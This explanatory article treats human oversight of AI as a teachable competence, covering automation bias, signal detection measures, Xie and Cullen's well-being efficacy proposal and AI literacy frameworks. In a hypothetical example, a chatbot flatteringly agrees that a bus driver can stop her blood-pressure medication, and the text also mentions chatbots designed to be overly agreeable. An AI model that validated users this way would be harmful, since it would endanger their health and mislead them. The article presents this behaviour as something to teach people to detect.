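# Human oversight of AI as a competence that can be taught

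## What a person overseeing an AI system has to do

Human oversight of AI is the work of monitoring an AI system, judging whether its outputs or actions are acceptable, and intervening when they are not. For example, a radiologist checks a program's reading of a brain scan and corrects the report, or an operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and halts one that is heading for a colleague. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, defines oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation selects people, trains them and gives them a place in its procedures. Under this framework, oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. An overseer therefore has the task, training and authority to do this work, unlike someone who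 happens to spot a mistake.

The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, and many ethical guidelines ask for the same. But current laws do not specify which competencies an overseer needs, as *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* points out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which polices EU institutions' use of personal data, has warned that simply adding a person to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes.

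Whether the ability to oversee AI can be taught depends on what sort of ability it is, and people disagree about that. Some treat it as a general capacity that schools could build in everyone, others as a job role for which employers train particular staff. A third group thinks oversight depends mostly on the design of the system and the conditions of work. Others doubt that anyone can check work they could not do themselves. All of them are arguing about the same set of tasks, so it helps to know what those tasks are.

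### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

People often describe oversight as keeping a "human in the loop", but they use the phrase for very different arrangements. The usual convention, which Johann Laux follows in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, is that a person in the loop takes part in every decision, while a person on the loop watches the system's overall operation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) make this distinction more precise with a causal test of whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, she is in the loop, and they call her a gate. If it would, and she can stop or change what the system does, she is on the loop, and they call her a switch.

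Two banks might each use a program to draft letters refusing loan applications. At the first, a letter goes out only after an officer clicks "approve". At the second, it goes out after ten minutes unless the officer objects. The two officers may see identical screens, but if they do nothing, only the second bank's letter goes out.

A person on the loop can act at different times. She can watch live and step in at once. She can review the logs every week, which is too late to change decisions already made, but it can improve later ones. Or she can set limits before the system runs and revise them as results come in. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. A driver cannot correct that braking while it happens, but one who can adjust the brake's sensitivity still has some control over it. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt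 and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg adds another activity, re-examining an output after the person it affects has contested it.

These arrangements require different abilities. An approver is prompted to look at every case, but may start approving them without looking. Someone monitoring the system live has to notice problems without a prompt, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong. Someone setting limits has to anticipate problems.

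Baum and Laux define an overseer, in the legal sense, as someone who is "systematically prepared" to monitor an AI system consciously and to intervene, and who is in a position to do so, with the aim of substantially reducing the risks. By this definition, a person who must click "approve" and does so without judging is not an overseer. Neither is an untrained person, even if she is in a position to intervene. Baum and Laux leave open how much preparation is enough, and they concede that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough".

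Baum and Laux accept that a careful approver may also monitor, judge and intervene, which makes the same person a gate and a switch at once. They worry about combining the roles because someone whose job is to keep the process moving loses some of the distance she needs to question it.

### The steps, and the ability each one needs

Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's work as a loop in which she monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then checks the effect. She has to know what the system is for before the loop starts, and she often has to tell someone else what she found. One of their examples is a program that estimates the probability of acute bleeding in each head scan. With details added for one patient, the steps look like this.

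| Step | What the radiologist does | Ability it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the system is for | She knows that the program looks for fresh bleeding and ignores tumours | Knowledge of the system's purpose, limits and usual failures |
| Notice an anomaly | She sees a low probability next to a scan with a bright patch | Attention, and knowing which cues matter |
| Judge it | She concludes that the patch is blood and that delay would endanger the patient | Skill in reading scans, and a sense of what is at stake for the patient |
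| Decide | She overrules the program without waiting for a second scan | Weighing the cost of acting against the cost of waiting |
| Intervene | She rewrites the report and calls the ward | Command of the controls, and the authority to use them |
| Report | She tells the clinical safety officer what the program missed | Describing a failure so that others can trace it |

Noticing that an AI system has become less reliable is harder than it looks. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to zero over four rounds. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned without being asked that the AI had got worse, and eighteen did when the researchers asked.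 The participants worked in a laboratory, with headphones and almost no information about the patient, so the figures may not carry over to a ward, where doctors have more information but less time.

An overseer has to judge whether an AI system's decisions are ethical as well as accurate. A program that ranks job applicants may correctly predict whom the firm would have hired in the past and still treat some applicants unfairly. To notice this, she needs ethical discernment, the ability to recognise that a situation raises a moral question and to judge it well. She also has to recognise what the people affected need, even when their needs conflict.

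Reporting tends to get the least attention, though some failures can't be found any other way. Gaube and colleagues distinguish frontline overseers, who correct single outputs as they appear, from developers, who look for drift across thousands of cases, and compliance officers, who enforce the rules. The radiologist can correct one report, but only someone who collects such corrections can see that the program misses bleeding in one group of patients, and then restrict its use.

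### Four conditions, and what training can do for them

A person may have all these abilities and still fail to prevent harm, because the button doesn't work or they have been on shift for fourteen hours. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identify four conditions that must hold for a person to do that reliably.

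An overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. She lacks this if the stop button does not work or her workplace routinely ignores her objections. She needs epistemic access, which is enough, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know which action would avert it. She needs self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues describe how this can fail in a job watching autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. Their example of a failure here is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and has the power, knowledge and self-control he needs, but overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

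The first three conditions are the ones philosophers commonly require for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

Competence is deliberately left off the list of conditions. On their account, being competent means knowing what to do and being able to do it, and the conditions already cover both. Competence makes a person more likely to meet the conditions and keep meeting them, and they doubt that someone without it could oversee effectively at all.

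They argue that training could in principle help with all four, and it can, but very unevenly. It helps most with epistemic access, because people can study how a system fails and practise on its errors. For self-control, a course can teach overseers to recognise when their attention is slipping, though it cannot make a dull job interesting or a tired person rested. Training can also improve the fit of someone's intentions by explaining what the role demands, but it has less to offer a personnel manager who has to watch for unfair rankings and whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly. It helps least with causal power. It can teach overseers to use the controls better, but it cannot add a control, grant authority, or extend the time to intervene when an overseer has only half a second.

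Sterz and colleagues reached this mapping by reasoning, and they say parts of it still need considerable empirical research. Still, it implies a limit on what education alone could achieve. Where the missing condition is power, more teaching will leave the overseer better informed but still unable to intervene.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

The best-known threat to an overseer's judgement is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and contrary evidence too little. A doctor who sees that an AI has labelled a heart recording "normal" before she listens to it may listen less closely and explain away a faint murmur.

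The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows automated advice that is wrong. For example, a recruiter turns down an applicant because the software ranks her low, although the CV in front of him meets every requirement. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an operator in a chemical plant watches the alarm panel, and because no alarm sounds, he doesn't notice the pressure rising on the gauge next to it.

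People also sometimes override a system that was right, because they distrust it or are too confident in themselves. An overseer should aim for appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a translator would keep the nine sentences a program got right and rewrite the one it got wrong.

Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the bias as laziness. When nothing goes wrong for a while, people are rewarded for being careless, and the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call the result "learned carelessness". Experience can thus make people worse at oversight, even though it makes them better at most jobs.

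### Catching more errors, or only suspecting more

If a reviewer catches more of an AI's mistakes after a course on avoiding automation bias, she may have learnt to spot them, or she may just be rejecting more of everything. To distinguish the two, *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to judgements based on noisy evidence, such as whether a face is familiar or whether there was a faint sound.

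In signal detection theory, each output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Most good outputs look fine and most wrong ones look odd, but both groups have exceptions, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the theory to people who work with decision aids, explains that a person with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two groups apart at all. The response criterion, written c, is how wrong an output must look before the reviewer rejects it. A negative c means that she leans towards rejecting.

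Two rates are enough to work out both numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that she rejects. A function called Z turns each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. The formula for sensitivity is the one that *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) used for people who sorted images into hazardous and safe:

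d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Before the course, the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, so she finds 30 errors and raises 95 false alarms. Her sensitivity is Z(0.60) − Z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. The course only makes her more suspicious. She now catches 80% of the wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 30% of the good ones, so she finds 40 errors and raises 285 false alarms. Her sensitivity is now Z(0.80) − Z(0.30) = 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.4. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a course that made her better at telling wrong outputs from good ones.

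| | Before | After a course that raises suspicion | After a course that raises sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, of 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Good outputs rejected, of 950 | 95 | 285 | 95 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Criterion c | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| All decisions correct | 88.5% | 70.5% | 89.5% |

The drop in her sensitivity from 1.5 to 1.4 could easily be due to chance, since there were only 50 wrong outputs. The change was in her criterion, the threshold at which she rejects an output. If she had skipped the course and just decided to reject 30% of the good outputs, her old sensitivity would have let her catch about 84% of the errors, slightly more than she catches now.

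Her new strictness finds ten more errors but raises 190 more false alarms, so it is still worth having if a missed error does more than nineteen times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be true for bleeding in the brain. But an employer can get the same result without a course, by telling her to reject more.

The example also shows how easily a test of training can mislead. A quiz with only wrong outputs would show her improving from 60% to 80%. A quiz with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs would hide the change, because she would score 75% both before and after the course. Overall accuracy on real work is also a poor guide, because a reviewer who approved everything unread would score 95%, more than any column in the table. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes this problem in research on AI assistance, where evaluations often report accuracy and agreement with the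 AI but not whether a design has shifted the user's threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes it for language models that check other systems' recommendations, and the same arithmetic applies to people.

A test of training has to mix wrong outputs with good ones and report how often trainees catch the wrong ones and how often they reject the good ones. It also has to be long enough, because on a short test a trainee may catch every planted error, say five out of five. The z-score for a 100% hit rate is infinite, so researchers by convention substitute a slightly lower rate.

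Signal detection measures how well a person notices and judges errors, but not whether she then acts on them or reports them. It also requires agreement on which outputs are wrong. People can usually agree that a scan was misread, but to call an output unfair, somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), ask whether an employer's overseer would even be bound by the interpretation of fairness that the maker of a hiring system had in mind. A recruiter who rejects a shortlist because it has too few women on it scores a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another, so her d′ depends on the standard even when her decisions stay the same.

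## The case that oversight is a capacity anyone can develop

In *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (December 2025), Yao Xie, a doctoral researcher at University College Dublin, and her supervisor, Walter Cullen, argue that human oversight is a distinct ability that people can develop. They think schools, professional training and adult courses should all help people develop it.

### Why Xie and Cullen start with people

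Xie and Cullen complain that laws and guidelines require oversight but rarely explain how anyone becomes capable of it. Legally requiring a company to put someone in charge of a system doesn't make that person good at the job. The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth thinks whole governance frameworks rest on a comforting image of "a capable, watchful person". One of his examples is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires oversight.

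Most people also use AI outside any regulated job. The review *Human 2.0?* describes how AI moved from narrow uses, such as recommending content, to the centre of daily life, where people now turn to it for therapy and companionship. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump lacks the employer, colleagues and fault-reporting procedure that support a nurse using a diagnostic program. Xie, Fadahunsi and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence for contextual well-being* that schools cannot wait until they feel ready, because young people already use these tools. The researchers worry that students who know little about AI or about their own well-being will base decisions on bad advice.

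Xie and Cullen also argue that harm can start with the desires, fears and interests people bring to AI. In the workplace examples of oversight, a person corrects the machine's mistake, but a system can also cause harm by giving people what they asked for. Oversight therefore includes examining a demand, even one's own, and restraining it if necessary. The condition of fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues set concerns an overseer who might treat others badly. For Xie and Cullen, a decent person can have the wrong intention for the situation because she is frightened and wants to hear that everything is fine.

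### Well-being efficacy and the three components of oversight

Xie and Cullen treat oversight as one dimension of well-being efficacy, their term for the capacity to keep one's agency, coherence and ethical clarity in complex, changing conditions. Well-being here means functioning well more than feeling happy. A person who can no longer tell what she thinks, or why she wants something, is poorly placed to judge an AI system's output.

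Well-being efficacy has four elements. Metacognitive awareness is noticing how one is thinking, such as when one has already decided and is only looking for support. Epistemic vigilance is care about whether a source deserves belief. Systems thinking is following the effects of a choice beyond the person who makes it. Shared responsibility means that many people are responsible for overseeing AI, including those who build it, use it and live with its effects.

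Oversight combines AI literacy, ethical discernment and awareness of human needs. AI literacy means knowing what the system can do and how it fails. Xie and Cullen think that knowing how AI works is necessary but not enough. Someone overseeing a hiring program, for example, also uses ethical discernment and awareness of human needs to notice unfair treatment. Xie and Cullen add that meeting some needs would cause harm.

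Suppose Maria, who drives a school bus, takes tablets for high blood pressure. They make her dizzy, she hates feeling like a patient, and her readings at home have been normal for months. She tells a chatbot that her blood pressure is fine now and asks it to confirm that she can stop taking them. The chatbot congratulates her and agrees that many people manage with diet and exercise.

If Maria has some AI literacy, she knows that the chatbot has not seen her medical record and that chatbots tend to go along with the way a question is put. She asks again, this time for the reasons against stopping, and learns that her readings may be normal because of the tablets. But if she badly wants permission to stop, the same knowledge would also help her rephrase the question until the chatbot says yes.

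Awareness of human needs makes her look at the request itself. She wants relief from the dizziness and permission to stop being a patient. Relief is a real need, and a doctor may be able to meet it by changing the drug or the dose. Wanting permission is understandable, but a chatbot that grants it could leave her with untreated high blood pressure and a higher risk of stroke.

A stroke at the wheel would endanger the children on the bus, but so would a dizzy spell, so quietly carrying on with the tablets isn't safe either. Ethical discernment lets her see that her decision affects the children too. She phones the depot to say that she shouldn't drive until a doctor has seen her, though she may lose a few days' pay.

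Maria also uses the four wider elements that evening. She shows metacognitive awareness when she realises that she worded her question to get a yes, and epistemic vigilance when she wonders how the chatbot could know. She uses systems thinking when she connects the tablets to the readings and the bus. She shares the responsibility by bringing in the doctor and the depot instead of deciding alone with a chatbot.

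In Baum and Laux's terms, Maria is a gate, because nothing happens to her tablets unless she acts. She is not an overseer in their legal sense, since nobody has systematically prepared her for the role. Xie and Cullen propose, in effect, to prepare everyone. Even with that preparation, Maria would control only her own decision. She can't change the chatbot, and it may agree just as readily with the next person who asks.

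### What they would have schools, employers and adult courses do

Xie and Cullen want AI literacy teaching to go beyond technical understanding and cultivate judgement. They want courses to develop metacognitive awareness, ethical discernment and relational sensitivity, meaning attention to how one's choices affect other people. They want this in general, professional and lifelong education, because a single course at school would miss every adult who left before chatbots existed. They recommend that organisations train staff to reflect on their own decisions and give people ways to take part in decisions about AI. They think institutions should develop their people at the same pace as their technology.

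They do not provide a syllabus and are still working on course design, but it's possible to imagine their approach in practice. School pupils might ask a chatbot the same question twice, once hoping for a yes and once for a no, and compare the answers. Nurses might discuss a case in which a patient's wish and a program's recommendation agreed and were both wrong. A public library might invite pensioners to bring the health and money questions they already ask their phones.

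In professional training, the proposal faces an unresolved dispute over whether using AI makes learners better or worse at thinking. The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* compares two papers on medical students. One presents AI as a support for reasoning, based on surveys of 372 senior students who used it under the supervision of experienced doctors over twelve months. The other warns of a "plausibility trap", in which convincing but false information misleads the learner. Epistemic vigilance is meant to protect people from this trap, but nobody has yet shown that a course in it would do so.

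### Would it outlast rules and cost less than audits?

Xie and Cullen describe education as a durable way for people to adapt, and they expect it to reduce dependence on costly external oversight. Rules usually name a kind of system or risk, so legislators have to revise them when the technology changes, and auditors have to come back for each new version. A person who has learnt to examine her own questions keeps that habit with every system she uses. No auditor will be in Maria's kitchen, so for conversations like hers the alternative to a capable user may be no oversight at all.

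The paper contains no cost figures, and whether education is cheaper than auditing depends on how many people use how many systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a course costs £100 a pupil and an audit of one chatbot costs £200,000. Teaching a million pupils would cost £100 million, enough to audit ten chatbots every year for fifty years. If nearly all of those pupils use the same few chatbots, audits look like better value, provided that somebody acts on the findings. The course looks better if each pupil uses hundreds of small apps that no auditor will examine. Refresher courses would add to the cost of education, as would the reform itself, which Xie and Cullen admit needs political, institutional and economic systems to work together.

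Users and auditors often can't catch the same problems, though the comparison also assumes they can. Parker (2026), in *Can AI Systems Be Designed to Support Human Autonomy and Societal Well-Being?*, recounts a whistleblower's 2021 allegation that Meta knew its Facebook algorithms were amplifying harmful content, including posts that worsened teenagers' body image and anxiety. The same systems drove engagement, and Meta struggled to act. A thoughtful teenager could have closed the app, but she saw only her own feed and could not have found the pattern across millions of others. An audit, in turn, would not reveal that Maria had phrased her question to get a yes. Xie and Cullen's claim is more plausible if it means that education leaves less for auditors to catch than if it means that education replaces them.

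Some of what a course teaches will age quickly. Counting fingers to spot AI-generated pictures was useful for a year or two. The habit of asking oneself "Do I just want this to be true?" should last longer, because it concerns the user and not the machine. So the argument that competence outlasts rules is strongest for ethical discernment and awareness of human needs, and weakest for AI literacy, which schools find easiest to put on a timetable.

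Habits can fade too. The closest evidence comes from courses that try to raise people's well-being directly, such as through exercises in gratitude or optimism. *How does family intellectual-cultural orientation correlate with adolescents' wellbeing literacy?*, a study of teenagers, cites a meta-analysis that found relatively small effects from such courses, and it cites researchers who say that the effects wear off. These researchers blame the courses for not building people's capability for well-being. If they are right, the effects of a programme that did build a capability might last longer, as Xie and Cullen would predict. But the researchers offered this explanation to account for disappointing results, and it needs to be tested separately.

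Researchers know how to run such tests. Wilkie, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials*, compared well-being programmes for adults by pooling randomized trials. This method can compare two programmes that no trial has tested against each other, as long as trials have compared both with something else. No trials of well-being efficacy exist to include in such an analysis. Xie and Cullen present their paper as conceptual groundwork, report no experiment, and say that tools for measuring the capacity are still in development.

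### Is it more than good judgement?

A sceptic could say that noticing one's own bias, doubting sources, thinking about consequences and sharing responsibility are just what sensible people do. Schools have long tried to produce sensible people, and they won't learn how from a new name. The name could even do harm if people counted every good decision about AI as well-being efficacy and every bad one as a lack of it, because the idea would then be impossible to refute.

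The best reply is that general good sense does not automatically carry over to every situation. British learner drivers take a separate test of hazard perception, although spotting hazards is only attention and foresight applied to roads. Chatbots lack cues that sensible people rely on. If Maria had told a friend about her plan, the friend might have hesitated or frowned, and Maria would have noticed. The chatbot has no face, and it is as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. A person with excellent judgement about other people may still need to learn to judge a chatbot's answers without those cues.

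This reply defends the three-component account of oversight better than it defends well-being efficacy. AI literacy ties oversight to a particular kind of machine, so there is something specific to teach and test. The four wider elements would be just as useful in other decisions, such as buying a second-hand car. To show that well-being efficacy adds something, researchers would first have to measure people's general reasoning and knowledge of AI, then show them conversations in which a chatbot agrees with its user, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. The concept would be worth keeping if well-being efficacy scores helped to predict who could tell these apart, beyond what the first two measures predicted. Otherwise, teachers could give the same lessons without using the term. The test should also use questions to which the participants want a particular answer, since people probably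 notice a chatbot's flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else.

Such a score would have to measure ability, not confidence, and the word "efficacy" makes that harder. *Exploring University Faculty's AI Well-Being*, a study of university teachers, separates self-efficacy, which is confidence in using technology, from AI literacy, which includes critical judgement of it. Xie and Cullen mean a capacity, but a self-rating questionnaire could easily measure confidence, and Maria probably felt very sure of herself just after the chatbot agreed with her. The related concept of wellbeing literacy could cause a different confusion. *Chain mediating effect of self-esteem and resilience*, a study of college students, defines it as the use of vocabulary, knowledge and language to look after one's own or others' well-being. That might help Maria say that she is afraid of being ill, but it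 would teach her nothing about chatbots.

Researchers can break a broad capacity into things they can observe. *From digital companionship to capability building*, a 2026 account of older adults who talk to chatbots, does this for several kinds of capability. Its suggested signs of emotional capability include using coping strategies independently and relying less on reassurance from AI. A researcher could check the second by counting how often people go back to a chatbot to hear the same comforting answer. The account also lists conditions that the capability depends on, such as a reliable, transparent system and access to human support, which for Maria includes a doctor with a free appointment.

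Xie and Cullen say that their framework draws mainly on Western traditions that emphasise autonomy and individual agency, and that its relevance elsewhere needs more work. This emphasis could distort any scale built on the framework. In many families, Maria's daughter and sister would routinely weigh in on the tablets, and one of them might catch the mistake. A questionnaire that rewarded Maria for deciding by herself would give her a low score even though her family's oversight had worked. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (2022) goes further, arguing that well-being is culturally specific and depends on social and political conditions far beyond individual users' control, so a measure of what each person can do may leave out much of what matters.

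Someone also has to decide which demands are harmful. This is simple enough when Maria restrains her own demands. But if a teenager asks a chatbot how to leave her family's religion, her parents may see a harmful demand while her teacher sees a legitimate need. Xie and Cullen recognise that needs conflict, but that alone doesn't settle who has the authority to restrain someone else's demand.

### What Xie has done since

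Xie proposes rules as well as education. *AI Contextual Framework* (Xie, 2025), published in the same year as the paper with Cullen, divides the uses of AI into three zones. In the first, which includes supply chains and predictive maintenance, AI could work freely. In the second, which includes medical diagnosis, it could support people's decisions but never replace them. In the third, which includes psychotherapy and palliative care, it could never stand in for human judgement. These rules would protect people who had never taken a course. Xie leaves open who would settle disputes about the boundaries, and a person who uses a general chatbot as a therapist crosses a boundary without anyone noticing.

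Her group's newer work puts more weight on surroundings. ContextWell Lab's *Building Well-Being as Human Infrastructure* describes well-being as a "trainable system level capacity" and says people still treat it as an individual concern when they should treat it as a problem of system design. A 2026 white paper from the group presents well-being and human oversight as infrastructure for AI systems that people can govern. This work moves Xie closer to those who think design matters most, such as Stefaan Verhulst (2026), a co-founder of New York University's GovLab. When a study asked experts which human capacities people must cultivate for the AI age, he answered that technological design and governance that put humans first are urgently needed.

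No published critique of Xie and Cullen's paper seems to have appeared by October 2026, and the studies that Xie's group has planned would test it only indirectly. In one, Xie and colleagues planned to interview 8 to 20 medical students, then spend two or three rounds seeking agreement among 12 to 20 experts on matters such as how to define "AI-assisted well-being literacy". They expected to count 70% agreement as consensus. This could give the field a shared vocabulary, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had become better at overseeing AI.

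The other study, University College Dublin's *An Exploratory Feasibility Study*, is a planned trial of a course with twelve students and no comparison group. Its registry entry lists it as not yet enrolling. The course, called ContextWell, combines an online webinar with AI-generated prompts to teach self-awareness, reflective thinking and decisions based on one's values. These are close to what Xie and Cullen want taught. But the researchers plan to look at whether universities can deliver the course and whether students' well-being and habits improve, and the entry mentions no task in which students judge an AI's output.

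The prompts could also make the results hard to interpret, because a student who goes to bed earlier when an AI tells her to may have become more reflective or merely more obedient. *Making well-being computable*, on Xie's own site, describes a larger version of the idea, in which AI systems would use behavioural data to detect risks to people's well-being and then step in. Xie intends these interventions to preserve people's agency, but the students would still need to know when to ignore them.

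## What AI literacy includes and how it is measured

To know when to ignore an AI system's suggestion, a person needs some idea of how such systems work and where they go wrong. Xie and Cullen classify this knowledge as AI literacy, the component of oversight that governments and researchers have done most to define. The definitions broadly agree that an AI-literate person can understand and use AI, but they differ over whether AI literacy includes ethics and whether deciding not to use AI counts as a skill. Most were written for pupils, students or ordinary employees, and an overseer needs some abilities that these groups rarely need.

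### The main definitions

Much of the vocabulary of AI literacy comes from two academic papers. Long and Magerko (2020) defined AI literacy as the competencies that let people understand how AI works, evaluate it critically, and communicate and collaborate with it. Ng and colleagues (2021) divided it into knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and ethical issues. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) points out that the steps from knowing to creating follow Bloom's taxonomy, an ordered set of learning goals that teachers use, while ethics applies at every step.

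The EU AI Act, which also obliges companies to support their staff's AI literacy, defines the term in Article 3(56). Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, summarises the definition as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition covers people affected by an AI system as well as those who supply or use it, so it includes a job applicant rejected by a hiring program. It does not mention checking a system's output.

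UNESCO published one framework for students and another for teachers in 2024. The student framework has four strands: a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and applications, and system design. The teacher framework adds teaching with AI and using it for professional learning. DigComp, the EU's general framework for digital skills, has 21 competences in five areas. The latest edition, DigComp 3.0, covers AI in all five areas and labels each statement by whether it concerns AI explicitly or implicitly.

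The most detailed list of AI literacy competences for schools is *Empowering learners for the age of AI* (2026), or AILit, from the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It has 19 competences in four domains, which cover engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The European Commission and the OECD released a draft in May 2025, took comments from over 2,000 people in more than 100 countries, and launched the final version on 18 June 2026 (Rowe, 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*). The draft had 22 competences, a number that still appears on some official pages, including the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AILit Framework*.

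The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* defines AI literacy as the technical knowledge, "durable skills" and "future-ready attitudes" people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. This definition is very broad, so the 19 competences are a better guide to what the framework covers. The table compares them with the two academic definitions and the legal one.

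| | Knowledge | Use | Evaluation | Ethics | Deciding not to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Magerko | How AI functions | Communicating and collaborating with AI | Evaluating AI critically | Less explicit than in later frameworks | Not in the definition |
| Ng and colleagues | Know and understand | Use and apply | Evaluate and create | A dimension of its own | No separate dimension |
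| AI Act, Article 3(56) | Skills, knowledge and understanding | Informed deployment | No mention of checking outputs | Awareness of risks and possible harms | Implied at most |
| AILit, final version | How systems work, their data and limits | Exploring ideas, making things, solving problems | Accepting, revising or rejecting outputs; testing systems | Present in all four domains | Explicit |

The last column matters because some people refuse AI for good reasons. Hossain studied 382 undergraduates at a US public university and identified a group, about 13%, who decline to use AI on ethical grounds. He argues that current frameworks fail to account for them. AILit now accounts for them to some extent, since Rowe describes refusing or limiting AI as a choice that can be responsible and informed. An overseer needs this option too, because she should be able to judge whether her employer should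 use a hiring program at all, as well as how to use it well.

Xie and Cullen treat ethical discernment as a component of oversight separate from AI literacy. AILit includes ethics in AI literacy, and the version revised after the consultation also gives more weight to reflection, self-regulation and well-being. People who disagree about whether AI literacy is enough for oversight may therefore only disagree about how much the term covers.

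### Which of these skills an overseer would use

Several of the 19 competences in the AILit Framework are close to the work of an overseer. The most relevant is evaluating whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. The framework's interactive version lists all the competences with classroom examples. In one exercise, pupils plan an itinerary for a tourist visiting their home town. Their teacher gives them an AI system's restaurant recommendations, and they check other sources to find out which are outdated or invented. Then they decide whether a visitor would like the remaining places. The pupils are practising appropriate reliance on a small scale, and the exercise works partly because they know their own town.

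Other competences cover a system's limits and the decision to rely on it. Pupils read model cards, short documents that describe a system's training data, intended uses and limitations. In another exercise, the teacher calls out everyday tasks, and pupils walk to a corner of the room labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice to classmates in other corners, and move if someone convinces them. Older pupils examine screenshots of chatbots for features that may be there to keep people using them, such as overly agreeable replies. That lesson could have helped Maria, the bus driver who asked a chatbot for permission to stop taking her tablets.

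Monitoring and evaluating AI use while solving a problem is the competence closest to live oversight. Pupils watch short videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. Older pupils use AI-generated messages in a campaign on a local issue. They set checkpoints to compare the messages with their goals, and reassign tasks when the AI's output doesn't meet those goals.

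But these exercises leave out sustained monitoring. Pupils who watch a video in class know it contains something worth discussing, and pupils who run a campaign choose when to stop and look. A person watching warehouse robots for eight hours has no such prompt to pay attention.

AILit's 19 competences also leave out shutting down a system that other people depend on. Pupils learn to redirect an AI tool or improve its output themselves, which is the right skill for making a poster campaign. But discussing when a driver should take the wheel is different from taking it in time, and someone who stops a machine also has to know what happens next. For example, a robot that stops in front of a fire exit blocks the way out.

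None of them deals with pressure to approve either. The corners exercise teaches pupils to argue and to change their minds when they hear a good reason. A claims handler with 200 files on her desk and a manager asking why she is slow needs instead to be able to keep refusing when she has heard no good reason to approve.

These gaps are understandable in a framework for schools, since pupils aren't responsible for overseeing AI at work, but they mean that AI literacy lessons alone are unlikely to produce competent overseers. Interface doesn't expect them to. Its brief divides employees into three cumulative tiers: general awareness for all relevant staff, more specific training for people whose jobs require AI, and a top tier for those who operate or oversee high-risk systems. Only the top tier includes monitoring, recognising malfunction and drift, and knowing when and how to intervene. Even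 this tier doesn't address pressure to approve, though it does require employers to assess each overseer's competence and document the result.

### Asking people, testing them and watching them

Suppose a library wants to know whether Tom, who uses a chatbot to help answer readers' questions, can tell when it has invented a book. The library could ask him whether he can, test what he knows, or watch what he does. The table illustrates these three ways of measuring competence with made-up items.

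| Method | Sample item | What Tom's result would tell the library |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report scale | "I can tell when a chatbot's answer needs checking." Tom rates his agreement from 1 to 7. | How able he feels |
| Knowledge test | "Why might a chatbot recommend a book that does not exist?" Tom picks one of four explanations. | Whether he understands one way in which chatbots fail |
| Behavioural task | Tom gets ten recommendations, three of them for invented books, and a catalogue. The library records which ones he passes on to readers. | Whether he checks, and what he does with the result |

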